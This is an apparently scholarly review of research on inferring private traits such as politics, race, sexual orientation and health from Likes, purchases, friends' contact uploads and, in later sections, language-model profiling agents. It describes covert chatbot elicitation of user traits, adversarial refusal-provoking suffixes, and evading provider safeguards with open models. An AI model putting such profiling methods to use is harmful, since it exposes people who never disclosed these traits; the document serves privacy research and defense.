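A few Likes closely related to a trait can predict it better than hundreds of miscellaneous ones. Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017), in *Parsimonious data*, asked Danes which of nine parties they would vote for and looked up which politicians' posts they had liked. The most recent such Like alone predicted the party correctly for 43.9 percent of people, while a model based on 19 survey items about background, values and political issues was correct for 35.8 percent. With two years of political Likes, accuracy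 rose to 60.9 percent, and it was 70.8 percent among people with at least seven such Likes.

Accuracy was higher still for people who had seven or more political Likes and had given at least 80 percent of them to one party. Simply guessing that party was right 91 percent of the time. But only 153 of the 659 people in the study met that condition, and they had more or less made their vote public. Liking a politician's posts is closer to disclosing one's politics than liking Hello Kitty is, so the study is better evidence about careless disclosure than about inference from ordinary tastes. According to the study, about 23 percent of Danes had liked any political post, and the method can't classify the rest.

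### Has accuracy improved since 2013?

In *Social world knowledge*, Lotan and Minkov (2023) used the accounts that people follow on Twitter. From the lists of 1.3 million users, they computed a set of numbers for each of about 200,000 popular accounts, so that accounts with the same followers got similar numbers. They then averaged these numbers over the accounts each person followed and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. This is a more modern version of the two steps used on Facebook Likes.

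*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,248 American customers who had donated their order histories. The study recorded only whether each customer had ever bought from each of 1,619 product categories. The table gives the AUCs for traits that at least two of the three studies covered.

| Data | Gender | Black or African American | Party | Smoking |
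|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Likes, 2013 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Twitter follows, 2023 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.80 | – |
| Amazon purchases, 2025 | 0.91 | 0.81 | – | 0.73 |

The results are strikingly similar given how different the data are, but the studies covered different populations, so the comparison can't rule out that methods have improved. The one large gap, for race, may come from how the studies were set up. The Facebook and Twitter models only had to tell African Americans from white people, while the Amazon model had to tell Black customers from everyone else. The labels also differed. Amazon customers stated their own race, while researchers judged ethnicity from profile pictures in the Facebook study and paid workers judged it from whole profiles in the Twitter study. It might be easier to predict how others perceive someone's race than how that person would report it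 in a survey.

Some purchases also strongly predict a trait on their own. Buying rolling papers multiplied the estimated odds of marijuana use in the household by more than 30, and buying a container for used needles multiplied the odds of diabetes by more than 7. For race, age and gender, Berke and colleagues instead found many weak predictors, such as pickles for being white. A random 15 percent of the categories was enough to predict gender with an AUC above 0.8, although some category labels contained the word "men" or "women".

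The abstract by Berke and colleagues reports an AUC of over 0.8 for diabetes, but this figure should be read with caution because it comes from a small subgroup. The AUC for the full sample was 0.61. Because the survey asked about the whole household, they also tested people who live alone and don't share their account, and for this group the AUC was 0.82. Only 61 people in the group had diabetes, and the test used about a fifth of the data, so the result rests on roughly a dozen of them. If removing other people's purchases fully explained the increase, marijuana use should also have become easier to predict, but its AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.59.

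Other recent results are weaker. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) used the public Spotify playlists of 739 people. Its best system was a graph neural network that linked playlists with a song in common. The paper reports F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found and runs from 0 to 1. A much simpler method than the network got the best F1 for smoking, 0.61, compared with 0.44 for a random classifier. The best F1 for country was 0.18. These scores don't support the paper's description of the threat as "alarmingly accurate".

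*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports at best 76 percent accuracy in inferring gender on MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings. About 72 percent of the people in that dataset are men, so always guessing "male" would be nearly as accurate. Web searches may be more revealing for some traits. Zaman and Garimella studied 212 Indians who donated several kinds of records and found that search histories were especially good at exposing religion and income.

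A company with fuller records could probably infer traits more accurately than the academic studies did. As Berke and colleagues added product categories to their model, its accuracy leveled off for gender but was still rising for race, diabetes and being over 55 when they had added every category.

### Do the figures hold for people who keep a trait private?

Nearly all of these numbers come from people who agreed to be studied, and privacy concerns can affect who agrees. The Danish study started with 3,050 randomly selected people, of whom 1,216 shared their Facebook identity. The final sample was about 23 percent smaller than the researchers had expected, and they attributed most of the shortfall to privacy concerns. So the study may have missed many of the people who would most object to the inference. Matz and colleagues began with 7,180 paid respondents and kept 2,623. Those they dropped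 included 1,580 who had too few Likes or had written too little.

Labels taken from profiles have the same problem that Zheleva and Getoor acknowledged, that people who disclose a trait may differ from those who don't. In the 2013 study, a man counted as gay if the "Interested in" field of his profile listed only men. Men who left it blank were not in the test, so the AUC of 0.88 may be too high for them.

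Evidence from politics indicates how large such a gap can be. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018), a review of 327 studies, describes one by Cohen and Ruths that predicted political orientation from tweets. Accuracy was 91 percent for politicians, 84 percent for users who stated their politics on their profiles, and 68 percent for users who talked about politics without declaring a side. The study used words, not Likes, but the same selection affects any study whose labels come from people who volunteered them.

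The studies of Danish voters and Amazon customers avoid this weakness because people gave their answers in surveys, and the predictions still worked well for party and gender. Researchers have checked predictions of the most sensitive traits much less. Hinds and Joinson found 241 studies that predicted gender, but only eight on religion and seven on sexual orientation, two of which used Likes. They also complain that many papers report accuracy without a breakdown of errors, so readers can't work out how many flagged people were flagged wrongly.

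Old Likes seem to remain informative for a long time, even though tastes change. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, collected ten years of Likes from 601 Italian users and compared each year's with a personality test taken at the end. The correlations were small, with the strongest averages around 0.15, but most were about as strong for old Likes as for new ones. Openness to new experiences, however, correlated more strongly with recent Likes. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020) recommends using a person's entire history of Likes to measure current musical taste, because the last few years alone could mislead.

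This is only indirect evidence about religion or politics, because it concerns personality and musical taste. A person's ethnicity or religion is probably more stable than their taste in music. A trained model can still go out of date if an item's audience changes. A band that mostly teenagers liked in 2012 may now have fans in their thirties, and a model trained in 2012 would get their ages wrong. Whoever runs the model can fix that by retraining it on newer data, as Cecconello and colleagues suggest for playlists.

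## Can a trait be inferred about someone who shares nothing?

The people in the studies so far all had records, such as a profile, a list of Likes or a purchase history. Someone who never joins a platform has no such record there, but friends who join may give the platform information about them. Critics of Facebook call the result a *shadow profile*. In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) distinguish full shadow profiles, which describe people who have no account, from partial ones, which add facts that members chose not to share. Zheleva and Getoor's imagined attacker wanted the partial kind.

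### How non-users enter the network

Many apps offer to find a new member's friends by uploading the phone numbers or email addresses in the member's address book, which the platform compares with those of its existing members. An entry that matches nobody belongs to a non-member, and the platform can record an edge in its social graph between that person and the uploader. Suppose Maria has no account, but three members upload address books that include her number. The platform can treat the number as a node with three edges, even if it never learns her name.

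When Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues studied such uploads in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (2012), Facebook was asking new members for their email password so that it could read their contacts. Some current upload features collect less. OpenAI says on a help page from February 2026 that it may process a non-user's phone number if an acquaintance uploads contacts, but that it receives no names or email addresses. It also says in its European privacy policy that it will tell the uploader if the contact signs up later, so it must keep some record connecting the two.

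Horvát and colleagues asked whether a platform could also work out which non-members know each other. Nobody has a complete map of who knows whom, so the researchers used the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities and treated each university as a whole society. They labeled some students as members and the rest as non-members, and assumed that a fraction of the members disclosed all their contacts. Then they hid the friendships between non-members and tried to predict them.

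For each pair of non-members with a member friend in common, the researchers computed features such as the number of shared friends and how densely those friends were connected. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on data from four universities and used it to make predictions for the fifth. Under certain conditions, about 40 percent of the pairs it selected knew each other, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2012). It selected as many pairs as there were real friendships, so it also found about 40 percent of those friendships. This is far better than guessing, since most pairs with a common friend were not friends.

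Predictions generally improved as more people joined and as more members disclosed their contacts. It made little difference whether the simulated members joined independently or followed their friends. But the study assumes that non-members' friendships have the same structure as members', and that Facebook friendships resemble the contacts in an address book. It also predicts only ties, so someone would still have to infer Maria's religion or orientation from them.

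### Replaying Friendster's growth

Predictions about non-users are hard to check because non-users have no profiles to compare them with. Researchers can get around this with data from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. The Internet Archive saved its public pages, and users' ID numbers show the order in which they joined. A researcher can pick a moment in the past and treat everyone who joined later as a non-user. The researcher then makes predictions about them using data from the people who were already members, and checks those predictions against the profiles the later joiners went on to create.

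Sarigol and colleagues used the first 20 million accounts, of which 3.4 million had public profiles. They defined orientation by combining a user's gender with the genders the user wanted to date or have a relationship with. For each user, they counted the genders, orientations and relationship statuses of people one, two and three steps away. The data contain only about six friends per person because they leave out friendships with private profiles. A company with the whole network could therefore probably have predicted more.

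They first tested partial shadow profiles by hiding the details of a random share of the million or so users who had stated an interest. Lesbians made up about 2 percent of this group. Precision for them reached 60 percent, but the method found only 2 to 4 percent of them. At the highest figures for both, it would find 40 of every 1,000 lesbians and wrongly flag about 27 other people. The method would miss most lesbians, but a woman it flagged would have good reason to worry.

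For full shadow profiles, Sarigol and colleagues found that orientation became more predictable as the network grew and as members shared more. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, extended the replay to relationship status and reported that the effects of network size and disclosure multiply. To see why they would, suppose Maria has 100 contacts. If 20 of them have joined and half of those upload their address books, ten uploads include her number. Doubling either the number who join or the share who upload gives 20 uploads, and doubling both gives 40.

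Accuracy need not rise in step with the number of uploads, because the fortieth friend usually adds less than the first. But Garcia, in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, a set of lecture slides, reports that performance grew with network size t, with the share of members who disclose ρ, and with their product. The simplest formula with these three terms is

performance = a + b·t + c·ρ + d·t·ρ

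where a, b, c and d are constants. A small increase in ρ then raises performance at the rate c + d·t, which is higher in a larger network. So the same habit of uploading address books exposes outsiders more on a large platform than on a small one.

The Friendster replays have two weaknesses. Nobody recorded which members had shared their contacts, so the researchers simulated the sharing, using friendships as a stand-in for address books. Also, all the "non-users" eventually joined and stated the trait publicly, and people who never join may have different friends or be harder to predict.

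Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, addressed the first weakness with data from Twitter, where each post records the app that produced it. They assumed that anyone who had posted from Twitter's phone app had shared their contacts, although some may have refused permission. For each person in a random sample, they guessed the most common city among contacts who had joined earlier and used the app. The median error was 69 kilometers, compared with about 6,300 for guesses based on random users, and the city was right 32 percent of the time. Location is probably an easy case, since people mostly know others who live nearby. The result is better evidence for the general idea of a shadow profile than for any particular accuracy in guessing religion or orientation.

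### Could be built, or was built?

These studies show that a platform could have inferred traits of non-users, but they don't show that any platform did so. Sarigol and colleagues state this in their abstract, and Garcia made the same point in the Science News article *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

The evidence that Facebook stored contact details is better. Sarigol and colleagues describe a bug, revealed in 2013, which indicated that the company kept members' phone numbers and email addresses taken from other people's contact lists. At a congressional hearing in 2018, Representative Ben Lujan accused Facebook of collecting data on people who had never signed up, and said it told non-members who wanted to see their data to create an account (Fortune, 2018). Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, defended the collection as a security measure.

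Facebook later told senators in writing that it "does not create profiles for people who do not hold Facebook accounts", according to KitGuru, a technology site. Its accompanying explanation covered people who visit websites containing Facebook's tools, not people in members' address books. A company could also keep a non-member's number without predicting anything from it, so neither the bug nor the hearing shows that Facebook inferred non-members' sensitive traits.

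### How much do friends' posts reveal?

Friends' writing may also resemble the absent person's. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) estimated how well anyone could predict a Twitter user's words from other people's posts. They collected the posts of 927 users and of the 15 people each user mentioned most often, about 31 million posts in all.

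Their method looks for runs of words that the user's contacts had already written. For a user A and one contact B, the estimate is

h = N_A · log₂ N_B ÷ ΣΛ_i

N_A and N_B are the numbers of words that A and B wrote. Λ_i is the length of the shortest run of words, starting at A's i-th word, that B had not written before. The longer the runs that B had already written, the lower h is, and the more B's posts reveal about A's. If B wrote 262,144 (2¹⁸) words and Λ averages 3, then h is 18 ÷ 3, or 6 bits. Predicting A's next word is as hard as choosing among 2⁶, or 64, equally likely words, far fewer than the 5,000 or so different words that a typical user in the study had written.

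When a user has several contacts, the method uses the longest match in any of their texts. Bagrow and colleagues then used Fano's inequality to convert h into an upper limit on the share of words that any algorithm could predict. Their data included only 15 contacts per user, so they fitted a curve to the results and extended it to an unlimited number of contacts.

| Posts available | Estimated limit on words predicted |
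|---|---|
| Strangers' posts only | 51.2% |
| Contacts' posts only | 60.8% |
| Contacts' posts and the user's own | 64.0% |

The abstract reports that social ties alone provide 95 percent of the achievable accuracy, which is 60.8 divided by 64.0. That figure overstates how much friends reveal, because strangers provide 80 percent by the same calculation. Much of what makes words predictable is common phrases and topics in the news. It is fairer to count only the predictability above the strangers' level. Contacts add 9.6 points to that level, and contacts together with the user's own posts add 12.8, so real ties supply about three quarters of the gain, which is still a large share. The 60.8 percent is also an extrapolation, and the fitted curve gives about 56.6 percent at 15 contacts.

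Bagrow and colleagues suggest that a platform could in principle profile someone who is not on it. Their data are weak evidence for this, because everyone they studied was an active user. They identified each user's contacts from the user's own posts, which a non-user doesn't write. Contacts who mentioned the user often were also more informative, and some of what they wrote may come from conversations that would not have happened without the user. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that a person's departure can also change what their friends write.

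The limits also apply to predicting words, not traits. An algorithm could predict most of someone's words by getting common ones like "the" and "of" right without revealing anything about their religion, while a single rare word might reveal it. The Twitter study by Al Zamal and colleagues is more direct evidence because it found that neighbors' information predicted traits better than the user's own, but its subjects also had accounts.

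### What one person's refusal can't remove

Privacy rules often rely on consent, so that each person decides what to share about themselves. Maria can refuse to join a platform, but her friends' address books will still contain her number, and their profiles will still list their own traits. If one of the ten friends who uploaded her number removes it, the platform still has it from the other nine. Similarly, Anna, the loan applicant, could refuse to show the lender her bank account, but if her piano teacher applied for a loan and shared his, the lender would see her payments to him.

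Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, give a general account of such cases. A privacy dependency exists when one person's privacy depends on what other people do or disclose, and they identify three bases for it:

- Ties let an observer learn about Maria through people who know her. An uploaded address book is an example.
- Similarity lets an observer apply to Maria what is known about people like her. She need not know them. Predictions from Likes work this way, and so does homophily when the similar people are her friends.
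- Difference lets an observer learn about Maria from how she departs from others. If nearly everyone discloses something, her silence may itself look suspicious.

A shadow profile usually combines the first two, because the platform needs a tie to find Maria's friends and a similarity to guess her traits from theirs. Maria could try to limit inferences from ties by asking her friends not to upload her number, but she can't ask thousands of strangers with similar tastes to stop liking pages. Inferences from difference are even harder for her to prevent, since hiding can make her stand out more. In a 2022 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Natalie Ram reports that Barocas and Levy see limits on mass data collection as the best restraint on this last kind of inference.

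Barocas and Levy reject asking Maria's friends to consider her interests before they share anything as a general solution, because people already struggle to make decisions that protect their own privacy. In *The privacy dependency thesis and self‑defense*, Munch and Mainz (2023) object to the idea that people have a moral duty not to share information about themselves when it exposes others. They argue that such a duty would sometimes justify harming people to stop them from sharing. That conclusion is hard to accept about someone who fills in a profile truthfully, especially when each friend's contribution to the prediction is small and no friend can see what the others have disclosed.

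## What do language models add?

The methods described so far need examples of people whose trait is already known, which Anna's lender lacks. They also need new examples for each kind of data, since a model trained on Facebook Likes doesn't work on Amazon orders. A language model needs neither, because in pretraining it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and so picks up which words, places and tastes go with which kinds of people. Anyone can then give it a single person's record and ask it to infer the trait.

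### A prompt instead of a training set

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported the first broad test of this ability. In one example, a commenter mentioned getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. GPT-4 didn't need examples of users labeled as living in Melbourne, because ordinary writing about traffic connects hook turns with the city.

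The researchers read the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labeled eight traits by hand: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess matched their label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 percent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and worst on income (62.5 percent). They estimated that the model was 240 times faster than a human reader and cost a hundredth as much.

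The 85.5 percent measures agreement with human readers, and only where those readers had found an answer. Eight traits for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and the test used 1,066 of them, about a quarter. The researchers also took the comments from forums they thought likely to reveal something personal. The eight traits don't include religion, health, politics or sexual orientation.

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o infer the politics of Debate.org users who called themselves Republicans or Democrats, and of Reddit users who were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. GPT-4o guessed a side from each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then took a majority vote among each person's most confident guesses. With only texts from outside political categories, this method reached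 an F1 of 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org, where chance is 0.5. On single texts, GPT-4o slightly outperformed the best classifier the researchers trained on labeled examples (0.65 against 0.61 on Debate.org).

The Reddit figure is probably too high for ordinary users, since it comes from committed partisans and leaves out everyone in the middle. The differences between topics are more informative. On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed a person's party almost as well as arguments about politics, while music, sports and films revealed much less. Topics tended to be more revealing when the people who discussed them also discussed politics. A table of Likes captures the same kind of co-occurrence, but the model learned it from text in general.

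A language model can also ask questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions to find out its user's age, sex and place of residence. The users were also language models, instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot got 59 percent of the facts right. Real people might be more or less careful than these simulated users.

### Reading a long history

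An active Reddit user may have written a thousand comments, most of which reveal nothing. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system for inferring traits from such histories. It divides the work among four agents, which are language models with different instructions. One plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one proposes traits with evidence and a confidence score, and one merges the proposals into a profile and resolves contradictions.

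AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 facts per person for 250 Reddit users. The researchers classified 56 percent of these facts as sensitive, such as those about health or family life, and the rest as details that could help identify someone. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 facts against the posts and found nearly all correct. But they had no way to ask the users, so they would have accepted a fact as correct even if the post was a joke or a lie.

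AutoProfiler clearly beat the single prompt used by Staab and colleagues on SynthPAI, a set of synthetic profiles written by language-model agents, for which the correct answers are known. With GPT-5, for example, AutoProfiler got 97.5 percent of occupations right, compared with 78.2 percent for the prompt.

A later comparison, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that advantage. It ran both methods and its own on GPT-4o and scored them by the same rules. The table gives the percentage of traits inferred correctly.

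| Method | SynthPAI, eight traits | Real Reddit histories, age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 88.7 | 92.1 |
| AutoProfiler | 88.3 | 57.0 |
| GraphProfiler | 86.7 | 84.6 |

AutoProfiler's 57.0 is low mainly because it finished only 144 of the 208 real histories. Among the people all three methods could process, it scored 82.2, still below the plain prompt's 94.8. The scoring rules accepted the right country in place of the right city, which may have hidden some differences on SynthPAI.

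GraphProfiler's purpose is to show which posts give a trait away. It first turns a person's posts into a graph, as follows:

1. It stores each post as a separate numbered file.
2. A language model reads each post and lists the people, places, jobs, habits and other things in it, along with the relationships between them. Each entry keeps the number of the post it came from.
3. The program finds clusters of closely connected entries, and the model writes a summary of each cluster.
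4. To infer income, say, the program retrieves the entries that bear on income. The model makes a guess and cites the entries it relied on, and the program traces these back to the original posts.

This graph describes one person's writing, not a social network, so a friend appears in it only if a post mentions them. In one synthetic case, posts about budgeting, part-time work and student life produced entries such as "limited income", and the model inferred that the writer had a low income. After the researchers deleted the cited posts, the model guessed a medium income.

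On the real Reddit histories, the cited posts were a median of 2.6 percent of a person's posts for age and 3.1 percent for sex. A person could therefore try to hide these traits by rewriting only a few posts. The researchers tested a version of this by deleting every cited post for 30 people whose traits GraphProfiler had inferred correctly. When they rebuilt the graph and ran GraphProfiler again, it was still right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent when they deleted the same number of random posts instead.

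So the cited posts do matter, but the model can usually infer the trait without them, which shows redundant encoding within one person's writing. Sex is also easy to guess because there are only two options. Oddly, deleting so few random posts lowered the score by almost 12 points. Rebuilding the graph probably changes some answers by itself. If so, the 15-point gap between the two conditions is the better measure of what the cited posts contribute.

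Evidence is patchier for models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The best like-for-like comparison is in the AutoProfiler study, where replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 raised the plain prompt's accuracy by 0.4 to 4.5 points, depending on the trait. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Qwen3.6 models in a system called Argus, which keeps a list of uncertain guesses and checks them against other posts, images, and web and map searches. In a test on 50 invented social media users with ten posts each, Argus identified, at least roughly, 71 percent of the facts that the posts exposed, compared with 63 percent for a single agent with the same tools and 34 percent for a model that read only the text.

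These figures aren't comparable with the Reddit results, because a model invented the users and planted the clues. They also measure how many exposed facts a system finds, not how many of its claims are true. When the researchers removed Argus's verification step, the share of facts it found rose to 74 percent. Still, the gap between 34 and 71 percent suggests that a test on text alone can miss much of what an account reveals.

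### Likes, follows and friends as input

Few studies have given a language model a list of connections instead of text. Pretraining should help more when the list contains pages or groups, because people have often written about their names. A language model might connect the Flickr group "::PONX::" to the Mexican magazine of the same name without any member's profile. Pretraining should help less with Anna's piano teacher, whom almost nobody has written about. The teacher's link to the congregation appears only in other customers' payments, so a model given only Anna's bank statement has no way to find it.

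Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, came closest to testing what language models can infer from a follow list. They created 48 artificial accounts on X, formerly Twitter, and had half of them follow 25 news outlets, commentators and celebrities that fit the account's assigned politics. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were mostly more accurate on the accounts that followed others, but X suspended 21 of the accounts, and with 27 left the differences were not statistically significant. Even a larger test wouldn't have isolated the effect of the follow list, because the models could also see posts, names and pictures.

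The ads a person sees offer better evidence. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used 435,000 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad, summarized what each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined the summaries into a profile. With a prompt about Australian culture, it got gender right for 76 percent of people and party preference, which had five options, for 42 percent. For income, it did no better than always guessing the most common bracket.

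The party result is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared it with guesses drawn from national figures, which were right about 20 percent of the time. But always guessing the nation's most common preference was right for only 3 percent of these volunteers, so their politics were clearly unusual. If the model tended to guess a preference that happened to be common among them, that may have raised its accuracy. The same check is more favorable to the gender result, since always guessing the more common gender in this sample would have been right for about 64 percent.

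### Declining to name a trait

A model can infer someone's religion even if it declines to state it. Refusals are easier to measure than unstated inferences, but they were rare in the published tests. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that Google's models refused 10.7 percent of requests to infer traits, Anthropic's 2.8 percent and Meta's none. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments about subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter. In the 2025 tests on X accounts, GPT-4o and o3 never refused, even for suspended accounts that showed only a name and a picture.

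Current models are much better at keeping sensitive traits private when asked to. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found this in *InferPriv*, which tested assistants that write messages for a user. Each assistant had a memory of the user's life, including three records that pointed to a trait such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. It then handled a routine task, such as booking a hotel, that didn't require revealing the trait. A second language model read only the incoming request and the reply, and made three guesses about the user.

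When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the trait in fewer than 1 percent of cases, but the second model could still infer it in 25, 16 and 16 percent of cases, respectively. These figures subtract the guesses that were also right when the memory contained no sensitive records. For example, the assistant might act on a user's diabetes without naming it, by asking the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

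The percentages count a case if any of five replies revealed the trait, so the risk from a single reply is lower. The replies were also usually attempts to help. But the same behavior in a loan model would be a serious problem, and a check for forbidden words would not catch it.

### The model's internal picture of its user

Researchers can also look for the trait inside the model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user was, for example, an older adult or someone with little money. They then trained probes to predict these traits from Llama 2's representation of each conversation, a list of 5,120 numbers. The probes were logistic regressions, like the model that Kosinski and colleagues fitted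 to Likes. On conversations held back from training, the probes were right 94 percent of the time for gender, 96 for education, 97 for social class and 98 for age.

For those results, the researchers had added the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the end of the conversation, which invites the model to guess. They also trained probes without that addition, on the representation from which the model was about to answer the user. These probes were still 91 to 96 percent accurate, so the representation contained information about the attribute even without an invitation to guess it.

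To test whether the model uses this information, they pushed the representation in the direction of a trait:

new x = x + N · v

where x is the representation, v is the direction that a probe had learned and N is the strength of the push. They asked 30 questions per trait, chosen because the answer might depend on it, and had GPT-4 compare the answers produced by opposite pushes. With the second set of probes, GPT-4 matched each answer to the right trait 93 to 100 percent of the time. In one case, the model had first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After a push toward low social class, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

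This is strong evidence that the internal guess can change an answer, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversations. The invented users may have been stereotypes, which are easier to classify than real people, and pushing the guess may change it more than any real remark would. The 2026 experiments on implicit personalization partly address this, because a natural cue, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, led to the shift in recommendations.

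The paper's dashboard shows users the model's guesses about them and lets them change those guesses, so they can dispute inferences they would otherwise never see. Removing the information from the model's representation is a separate and harder problem.

### Rewriting text and provoking refusals

The oldest defense for text is to mask names, places and numbers. Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent, even though the tool had masked every place name it detected. Slang and local customs remained in the text, and the hook turn presumably would have too.

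Language models can do better through feedback-guided anonymization, in which one model tries to infer the trait from the text, a model rewrites the text to prevent that inference, and the two steps repeat. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) refines this into a method called TRACE, which also gives the rewriting model a list of the words that most influenced a guess and a step-by-step account of how an attacker might reason. The table shows how often an attacker could still infer the trait. The attacker was GPT-4o, except in the masking row, where it was GPT-4.

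| Defense | Synthetic comments | SynthPAI profiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
| Azure masking | 56% | 62% |
| Feedback-guided rewriting | 26% | 42% |
| TRACE | 27% | 34% |

GPT-4o did the rewriting in the last two rows. TRACE improved on the earlier method only for the SynthPAI profiles. The protection also varied by trait. When a version of Llama 2 tried to infer the traits, TRACE cut its accuracy from 74 to 7 percent for location, but only from 51 to 41 percent for income. Accuracy for gender fell from 79 to 53 percent, which the researchers treat as a remaining weakness, although random guessing between two options would be right about 50 percent of the time.

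Their second method, RPS, adds a short string of characters to the end of the text without changing the rest. A search program tries random changes to the string and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I" and then a word such as "cannot". Together with TRACE, RPS reduced the accuracy of four open models from 41–57 percent to below 5 percent. An attacker who guesses at random whenever the model refuses is right about 13 to 16 percent of the time.

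The search needs the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, so the researchers could not apply it to GPT-4o or Gemini. Qwen2.5 tends to answer even after an initial refusal, so it needed a variant that steers the model toward a wrong answer. A more basic weakness is that an attacker who notices the odd string can presumably delete it, leaving only the rewriting to protect the writer.

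Staab and colleagues proposed that providers train their models to refuse such requests, and warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing. Such training, or a provider's ban on profiling, could stop casual users, but neither constrains someone who runs an open model on their own computer. Du and colleagues masked names and places in posts by verified Twitter users, then used language models to profile the users from those posts. GPT-4 could name 86 percent of the account holders from profiles made with Llama 3, an open model, and 92 percent from profiles made with GPT-4. These were public figures whom GPT-4 already knew about, so ordinary people would be harder to name. But the small difference between the two models suggests that an attacker loses little accuracy by using an open model to avoid a provider's controls.

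## Why does deleting the attribute not stop a model from relying on it?

Anna's lender never recorded religion, but a company that does can comply with a ban on using it as an input by deleting the column. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". The trait still affects the model's predictions if both the remaining data contain enough information to recover it and recovering it helps the model with its task. Critics of blind models often establish only the first condition.

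### From redlining to redundant encoding

The problem is older than machine learning. When state and federal laws in the mid-twentieth century forbade American banks and insurers to discriminate by race, many firms responded by refusing to serve areas where most residents were African American. They did not have to consider any individual's race, because they could use the address instead. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) calls this practice, known as redlining, the classic example of intentional discrimination by proxy.

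Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini formalized redlining in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008). They studied rules that a program extracts from data, such as "applicants from this district are usually refused", and showed that removing every discriminatory attribute is not enough if someone can combine the rules with background knowledge.

Suppose 100 people from one district apply for loans and the lender refuses 80 of them. The lender doesn't record ethnicity, but a census shows that 90 percent of the district's residents belong to a minority. If the applicants match the census, at most 10 of the refusals went to people outside the minority, so the lender refused at least 70 of its 90 minority applicants, or about 78 percent. A rule that uses only the district can therefore be shown to affect an ethnic group, even though the lender has no data on ethnicity.

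*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) includes "discrimination based on redundant encoding" in its catalog of harms. This means replacing an explicit test for group membership with a practically equivalent one, as in redlining. The paper warns that membership may be "embedded holographically" in months or years of online activity. The comparison fits because each fragment of a hologram contains a blurred version of the whole image, so cutting off a piece doesn't remove any part of the picture. The encoding can have an effect even if nobody knows about it.

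*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) uses the term more broadly, for any way of predicting a protected attribute from other features, and rejects unawareness because such ways exist. Unlike the 2011 definition, which is about a decision that uses a substitute for the trait, this definition is about the data alone, so it can apply even when a model trained on the data has no use for the trait.

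### How weak proxies add up

A trait can be recoverable even if no single proxy is much good. Let S be 1 for people who have the trait and 0 for people who don't, and let x₁ to x_n be a person's values on n proxies. If the proxies are independent of each other within each group, Bayes' rule gives

log[P(S=1 | x₁…x_n) ÷ P(S=0 | x₁…x_n)] = log[P(S=1) ÷ P(S=0)] + Σ log[P(x_i | S=1) ÷ P(x_i | S=0)]

The first term on the right is the base rate, written as log-odds. Each proxy then adds to it or subtracts from it. Altenburger and Ugander derived a score for gender that is a sum of this kind, with one term per friend.

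Suppose a model has 25 independent proxies for a trait, and each is right 60 percent of the time, both for people who have the trait and for people who don't. Each proxy that points to the trait multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each that points away divides them by 1.5. If 15 proxies point to the trait and 10 point away, the odds are multiplied by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The person then has an 88 percent chance of having the trait if half the population has it, and a 46 percent chance if only a tenth does. With 20 of the 25 proxies pointing to the trait, the chance would be 98 percent even if only a tenth of the population has it.

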